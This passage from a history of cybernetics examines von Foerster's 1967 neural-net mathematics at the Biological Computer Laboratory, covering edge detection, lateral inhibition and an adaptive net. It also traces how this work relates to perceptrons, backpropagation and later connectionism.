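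Knowing the wiring is not enough either. Von Foerster showed this by replacing the linear elements in the −1, 2, −1 net with formal neurons that have a threshold of 1. Such a neuron fires when its middle input is on, unless both side inputs are on too. If all the pulses arrive in step, the net does not respond to uniform light and detects edges perfectly.

If the pulses arrive independently, and any lit fibre is on with probability p at a given moment, then in even light the neuron is on with probability p − p³, because the middle input must be on but not all three. On the bright side of an edge, one of the side inputs is always off, so the probability is p. The difference that marks the edge is therefore p³. This makes an edge much easier to detect in bright light (p = 0.9), where the neuron is on 90% of the time at an edge and 17% in even light, than in dim light (p = 0.1), where the figures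 are 10% and 9.9%.

Von Foerster noted that the reversed weights, 1, −2, 1, work better in the dark. At p = 0.1, a net with these weights is active 17.1% of the time in even light and 9% of the time on the bright side of an edge, so a clear drop in activity marks the edge.

### From single cells to tissue

All of this assumes that one knows every cell and its connections. Von Foerster cited an estimate of ten million neurons per cubic centimetre of human cortex. An experimenter who could place an electrode to within half a millimetre still wouldn't know which of about a thousand neurons it had reached. He therefore replaced the individual elements with densities of activity, and the matrix with an action function K, which gives the share of the activity at one point that reaches another. K is the product of two parts, one for where the fibres go and one for what their junctions do to the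 activity that arrives.

His main example is a pair of parallel layers of cells. Fibres grow from each point of the first layer straight towards the opposite point of the second, but random disturbances scatter them around their target in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Excitatory and inhibitory fibres scatter by different amounts, h₁ and h₂. At a distance Δ from the target, the action function is

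K(Δ) = a₁ exp(−Δ²/2h₁²) − a₂ exp(−Δ²/2h₂²)

If a₁h₁² = a₂h₂², excitation and inhibition cancel in even light. For example, inhibitory fibres that scatter twice as widely as excitatory ones need a quarter of the peak strength. Near an edge, the two no longer cancel. With these values, a cell at a distance h₁ on the bright side of a long straight edge gets 84% of its full excitation but only 69% of its full inhibition, so it responds. A cell equally far on the dark side gets 16% and 31%, so its response is negative. When von Foerster calculated the response to a bright square, the result was its outline.

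He was pleased that a useful net could come from noise in a simple growth program. But noise alone is not enough. The two kinds of fibre must scatter differently and their strengths must balance, and he conceded that the balance "requires adaptation". The formula is still in use. *Spatially local inhibition and synaptic plasticity together enable dynamic, context-dependent integration* models inhibitory inputs with a difference of two Gaussians, then sets negative values to zero.

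A further layer could pick out curves. In this layer, fibres excite a cell if they reach it from one side and inhibit it if they reach it from the other. The effects of points at equal distances on either side of a cell cancel if the points lie on a straight line, but add up if they lie on a curve that bends away to one side of the cell. The response depends on how the curve lies relative to the cell's axis, so this net is less general than the frog's detector for curved edges seems to be.

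For tissue in which all the cells act on one another, the sum over neighbours becomes an integral. Along a line, the response at x is

r(x) = s(x) + ∫ K(x − x′) r(x′) dx′

The unknown r appears on both sides, as it did in the square. Von Foerster credited this mathematics to Alfred Inselberg, with whom he had written a report on it in 1962. According to *Alfred Inselberg, 1936-2019* (Larson, 2020), Inselberg studied under von Foerster, worked at the BCL on mathematical models of the ear and of neural networks, and completed his doctorate in 1965. He later became known for parallel coordinates, a way of drawing data with many dimensions.

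The solution uses the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths. Because K depends only on the distance between two points, each wave in the stimulus produces a wave of the same length in the response, and one can treat every wave separately. If S, R and F are the strengths of a given wave in the stimulus, the response and the interaction function, then (apart from a constant that depends on how one defines the transform)

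R = S / (1 − F)

One division per wave replaces the set of simultaneous equations. It also gives the equivalent action net, since 1/(1 − F) is the transform of that net's action function.

Von Foerster applied this to inhibition that weakens with distance along a Gaussian curve. F is then negative, large in magnitude for long waves and close to zero for short ones. If the total inhibition is 0.6, as it was in the square, an even level of stimulation falls to 1/1.6, or about 63%, while very fine detail passes almost unchanged. A blurred peak therefore becomes narrower relative to its surroundings. He suggested that inhibition of this kind in the nerves of the inner ear might explain how sharply the ear locates a tone, which was also the idea behind the laboratory's sound analyzer. The shorter waves are enhanced only relative to the longer ones. None becomes stronger than it was in the stimulus,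 although he wrote that they "are always enhanced". The net cannot restore detail that the blur has removed completely, and it enhances equally fine noise as much as the detail.

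## Adaptation in the 1967 paper, and the relation to later connectionism

The nets described so far in "Computation in Neural Nets" have fixed connections that a designer has to choose. Near the end of the paper, von Foerster asked how a net could arrive at useful functions by itself. He began with a problem of stability. In 1962 he, Ashby and Crayton Walker had shown that randomly connected formal neurons with only excitatory junctions and a fixed threshold have no stable middle level of activity. Activity has one of two outcomes, which von Foerster called "fit or coma": it spreads through the whole net if each firing neuron makes more than one other fire on average, and dies out if each makes fewer than one fire.

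A net can settle in between if its own activity adjusts the thresholds. But changing a neuron's threshold may also change the function it computes, as when the two-input neuron changes from "or" to "and". McCulloch, Jack Cowan and others had therefore designed nets in which one part compensates for errors in another. Von Foerster instead used the change of function deliberately in his adaptive net.

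### A net that adapts by becoming quieter

The net has a row of sensors that detect shadows. Each computing unit reads two neighbouring sensors and can compute any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs. An adder sums the outputs of all the units and sends the total back to them. This feedback affects a unit's output only by changing which function the unit computes.

Von Foerster ranked the functions by "logical strength". A function is stronger if it is true for fewer of the four combinations of A and B, so "always on" is the weakest and "always off" the strongest. The units begin with weak functions, so the total is high. The high total moves all the units to stronger functions, which lowers the total, and the process continues more weakly.

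Suppose there are ten sensors and two objects, one covering three sensors and the other covering one: 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0. The nine units then give these totals, depending on their function:

| Function | Combinations for which it is true | Total for the two objects | Total in full light | Total in full shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A or B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
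| A or B, but not both | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| A and not B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"A or B, but not both" finds four edges, two for each object, so there are two objects. "A and not B" finds only the right-hand edge of each object, so its total equals the number of objects. Von Foerster expected the units to arrive at one of these functions or at "B and not A", which finds the left-hand edges.

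This is to be expected, because only four of the 16 functions are silent in both full light and full shadow: these three and "always off". Neighbouring sensors usually give the same reading, so these four produce the least activity over many scenes. A single scene would not be enough to distinguish them, since for the two objects above, units that copy sensor A give the same total as units that detect edges.

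However, "always off" produces even less activity. Von Foerster wrote that a little activity remains in the feedback loop whenever objects are in view, but he did not say why this activity would stop changing the functions. If it keeps changing them, the units end up permanently silent. The total is then zero, so the feedback cannot reactivate them.

The designer could make the loop ignore totals of five or less. In the example, this would stop the process once the units detect edges. But three separate objects have six edges and would restart it, so the designer would need to know roughly how many objects to expect. Another possible remedy is a source of random signals that turns on when activity is low, like the one in Babcock's automaton.

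The sketch leaves other things open too. A single formal neuron cannot compute "A or B, but not both", so each unit would have to be a small net or a more complicated kind of neuron. The units also have to change together, because if the unit at an object's left edge computes "A and not B" while the one at its right edge computes "B and not A", the net misses the object. Counting edges works here only because the objects lie along a line. Von Foerster reported no simulation of the net, so it is best treated as an illustration of an idea.

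### Twenty receptors and a memory without records

Von Foerster used the net to calculate how much information a property filter discards. If the number of objects in view varies around its average with a standard deviation of three, the count carries only about 3.6 bits, whereas 100 sensors can deliver up to 100. The real reduction is smaller because solid objects make neighbouring sensors give the same reading, so the sensors deliver far fewer than 100 independent bits.

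He then estimated how many receptors each unit should read. Specifying a logical function of n inputs takes 2ⁿ yes-or-no choices, one for each combination of inputs. An eye with N receptors delivers N binary digits. He considered the net properly matched to the eye when these numbers are equal:

N = 2ⁿ, or n = log₂ N

This gives about 7 receptors per unit for an eye with 100 receptors, 20 for one with a million, and 27 for one with 100 million. He concluded that in an eye with a million receptors, a unit is very unlikely to receive input from more than 20 of them.

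The calculation is correct, but he gave no reason why the two amounts of information should match. It also assumes that a unit can compute every function of its inputs. A formal neuron with n inputs can compute fewer than 2^(n²) functions, so n² choices are enough to specify one. For 20 inputs that is 400 choices, compared with about a million for an arbitrary function. The same matching rule would then allow about 1,000 receptors per unit. The lower estimate does not fit the human eye well. The eye has more than 100 million receptors but only about a million optic nerve fibres, so each fibre must draw on more than 100 receptors on average. However, von Foerster's estimate was for a single layer, and several layers together could cover a larger field.

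His conclusion about memory is more convincing. After adapting, the net behaves differently because of its past inputs, but nobody could reconstruct any past scene from it. Von Foerster thought that memory in living things works this way, as a change in how the whole system computes. He called theories of memory based on stored events "uneconomical bordering on the impossible".

He later explained the objection with the example of recognizing Uncle Joe. If the brain kept a catalogue of pictures, whatever searched it for the right one would need its own memory to know where to look and what Uncle Joe meant. He also pointed out that a person who remembers eating scrambled eggs produces words about the eggs rather than the eggs themselves. He thought an animal has no need to store the past because it will only encounter the future.

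This argument is strong against a passive archive with a separate librarian, but weaker against all stored records. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a net that holds particular patterns in its connection strengths and, when it receives a fragment, settles into the nearest one without a librarian to search for it. A net can therefore change its way of computing and also keep a record. People remember individual events, which von Foerster's adaptive net has no means of doing.

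### Learning from errors

Other researchers were already building machines that learned in a different way. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell designed the perceptron to recognize new shapes of a class after being shown a limited sample. Rosenblatt (1962) had meant "perceptron" as a generic name for theoretical nerve nets and complained that it made people think of a particular piece of hardware.

A simple perceptron is a formal neuron with adjustable connections and an outside source of correct answers. If the neuron's output is correct, nothing changes. If it stays silent when it should fire, the learning rule adds 1 to the connection from every active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If it fires when it should not, the rule does the reverse. For example, a neuron might start with two connections of 0 and a threshold of 1, and receive A alone, B alone, both and neither in a repeating cycle.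 After four corrections, both connections and the threshold are 1, and the neuron computes "A or B".

Widrow and Hoff's *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), from Stanford, described another machine that learned from inputs paired with the desired outputs. The Office of Naval Research supported both their work and the BCL's.

The only feedback in von Foerster's net was a single number, the same for every unit, that measured how active the net was. The net adapted to reduce this activity. It could find edges this way because edges are rare, but it could not learn to tell an A from a B because it was never given the correct answers. Babcock's connections, which grew stronger with use, also lacked any measure of error. The BCL's two main ideas about adaptation therefore lay outside the line of research that led to backpropagation.

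The perceptron's rule works for units whose correct output is known, but in a net with several layers, nobody specifies what the hidden units, those between input and output, should do. Barto and Anderson noted in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems* (1985) that one can build a net for any function, but that it is much harder to devise a way for the net to learn it. As late as September 1986, Anderson wrote in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* that this difficulty had limited the use of such systems.

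Backpropagation solves the problem with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a hidden unit with output h acts on an output unit through a connection of strength v, so that y = vh, and the desired output is t. With the error measured as E = ½(y − t)², a small change in h changes the error at the rate

dE/dh = (y − t) × v

If the output is too high by 3 and v is 2, the rate is 3 × 2 = 6, so h should fall. Repeating the calculation one layer back shows how to adjust the connections into the hidden unit, and the same step can be repeated back to the first layer. The units need a graded response for this, because a step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986.

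### Alex Andrew's claim

One member of the BCL, the British cybernetician Alex Andrew, did work on this problem. He spent a year there, in 1964–65 according to Glanville (2009) in *Comments on a Review*, and wrote a laboratory report on "significance feedback" in 1965. In *Artificial neural nets and BCL*, Andrew (2005) described backpropagation as one version of significance feedback, and the principle as arguably fundamental to much of the practical use of neural nets.

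The name suggests a close connection to backpropagation. In the equation above, v is the significance of the hidden unit, the amount by which the output depends on it. Multiplying v by the output's error gives the signal that backpropagation sends back. The dates also support Andrew, since Paul Werbos did not describe backpropagation until his doctoral thesis in 1974. But Andrew himself made the claim that the two are equivalent, and he made it in hindsight. It holds fully only if the 1965 scheme specified how hidden units should change their connections as well as how much they mattered.

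Even then, Andrew would not have been the first to use the mathematics. By 1961 the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had calculated the same kind of sensitivities by working backwards through the stages of a control problem. The case that Andrew's report influenced later work is weaker still. It did not appear in a journal until 1993, seven years after backpropagation became popular. It seems to have had little effect even at the BCL, since von Foerster's 1967 paper cites neither Andrew nor Rosenblatt.

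### Similar mathematics, different origins

Several later kinds of network use mathematics that also appears in the 1967 paper. The closest match is with the neural field models that Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan developed in 1972 and 1973 and Shun-ichi Amari in 1977. In a simple version, the activity u at each point x of a sheet of tissue follows

τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + s(x) + ∫ K(x − x′) f(u(x′)) dx′

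where s is the stimulus, K the interaction function, τ sets the speed and f turns activity into a firing rate. If the activity has settled, the left side is zero. If f also leaves the activity unchanged, so that f(u) = u, the result is von Foerster's integral equation for interacting tissue.

The later models therefore added time and a nonlinear f. With a suitable f, a patch of activity can stay in place after its stimulus ends, which is a possible mechanism for short-term memory. In von Foerster's linear equation, a stable net returns to rest when the stimulus ends.

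There is evidence of personal contact between von Foerster and Cowan. Cowan contributed to the 1962 book that von Foerster and Zopf edited from the BCL's symposium on self-organization, and von Foerster cited him in 1967. R. L. Beurle also contributed to the book, and his earlier study of activity in masses of randomly connected cells was a starting point for Wilson and Cowan. The two groups shared this source and knew of each other's subject, so von Foerster may have influenced Wilson and Cowan, but they could have reached their equations from Beurle's work without von Foerster's.

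A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, as von Foerster did with −1, 2, −1. In both kinds of network, the response moves with the object. Repeating a pattern also reduces the number of weights. Connecting every cell of a 20 × 20 grid to every cell of another takes 160,000 weights, but a repeated 3 × 3 pattern takes nine. Unlike von Foerster's network, convolutional networks learn many such patterns from examples, put nonlinear units between the layers and combine neighbouring responses so that the exact position matters less.

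Kunihiko Fukushima based an early network of this kind, the neocognitron of 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual system. Von Foerster had also cited Hubel, and their shared source in physiology is enough to explain the resemblance. The learning came from connectionism, including the work at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where researchers trained networks to identify digits (*Bell Labs and the neural network, 1986–1996*).

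Lateral inhibition appears in an even wider range of later work. In the late 1980s, Carver Mead and Misha Mahowald built a "silicon retina", a chip that subtracts the average light in a neighbourhood from the light at its centre. The weights −1, 2, −1 do the same on a small scale, since 2x − a − b is twice the difference between x and the average of a and b. The chip is also an analog machine modeled on nervous tissue, which is close to what the BCL was trying to build. But its designers were modeling the vertebrate retina, and lateral inhibition was already well known from Hartline's work.

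In Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing maps of 1982, units compete to respond to each input. The winner and its neighbours adjust their connections to resemble that input, so nearby units come to respond to similar inputs. Excitation at short range and inhibition at longer range can produce this competition. Von Foerster's difference of two Gaussians has the same shape, but he used it to outline a square, whereas Kohonen used it to decide which units should learn.

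Von Foerster stated clearly that a series of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, which is why a multilayer network needs nonlinear units. Of the resemblances to later connectionism, this is the weakest evidence of influence, because the result follows directly from multiplying matrices and anyone who studied layered networks could have found it.

### Why histories leave out the laboratory

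Müller found in 2000 that historians of cybernetics, artificial intelligence (AI) and parallel computing very rarely mentioned the BCL, although people who had worked there were important in all three fields. Former members and historians have offered several explanations.

Glanville, a cybernetician who defended the laboratory's later work, blamed the AI program for taking credibility and funding away from cybernetics, and Minsky in particular for his dismissive attitude. Minsky was on friendlier terms with the BCL than this suggests. In the interview by Weston and colleagues, Weston remembered him as a good friend of von Foerster's who visited several times a year. Weston partly blamed Rosenblatt, whose exaggerated publicity he thought had reduced support for the whole field.

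Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* is another common explanation. According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, the book led most researchers to neglect neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, discusses the more general argument that once a scientific controversy closes, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to keep its views plausible. These accounts may explain why the field declined, but not why the BCL in particular disappeared from its history. Rosenblatt was the book's main target, yet histories of neural networks regularly include him.

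Müller emphasizes the loss of funding. After 1969 the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research funds to projects with direct military applications, and the BCL had no such projects. Von Foerster sought retirement in 1974, and the laboratory closed about two years later. But its work had moved away from neural networks before the money ran out. A 1969 plan of its research lists "neurons and nets" among many topics, including logic, linguistics and speech. Family therapists, management consultants and sociologists took up von Foerster's later ideas, and they had little reason to preserve his work on networks.

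The laboratory was also poorly placed to pass that work on. Weston described it as "almost hermetically sealed" from the rest of electrical engineering. Humberto Maturana told Müller that von Foerster understood all the groups at the BCL, but that they did not all understand one another. Asaro adds that historians of AI concentrated on digital computers and their programs, and so overlooked the BCL, which was known for analog machines. He also notes that the fields separated late. Rosenblatt, Minsky, McCulloch and von Foerster attended the same conference on self-organizing systems in 1959.

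Asaro's explanation works better for AI than for neural networks, because Rosenblatt and Widrow also built analog hardware and historians remember them. Learning is probably the more important difference. After 1986, connectionists looked for their predecessors among machines that improved by correcting their errors, which included the perceptron but not the Numa-Rete. Andrew's report is the BCL work that would fit best into such a history, but it was also among the hardest to find.
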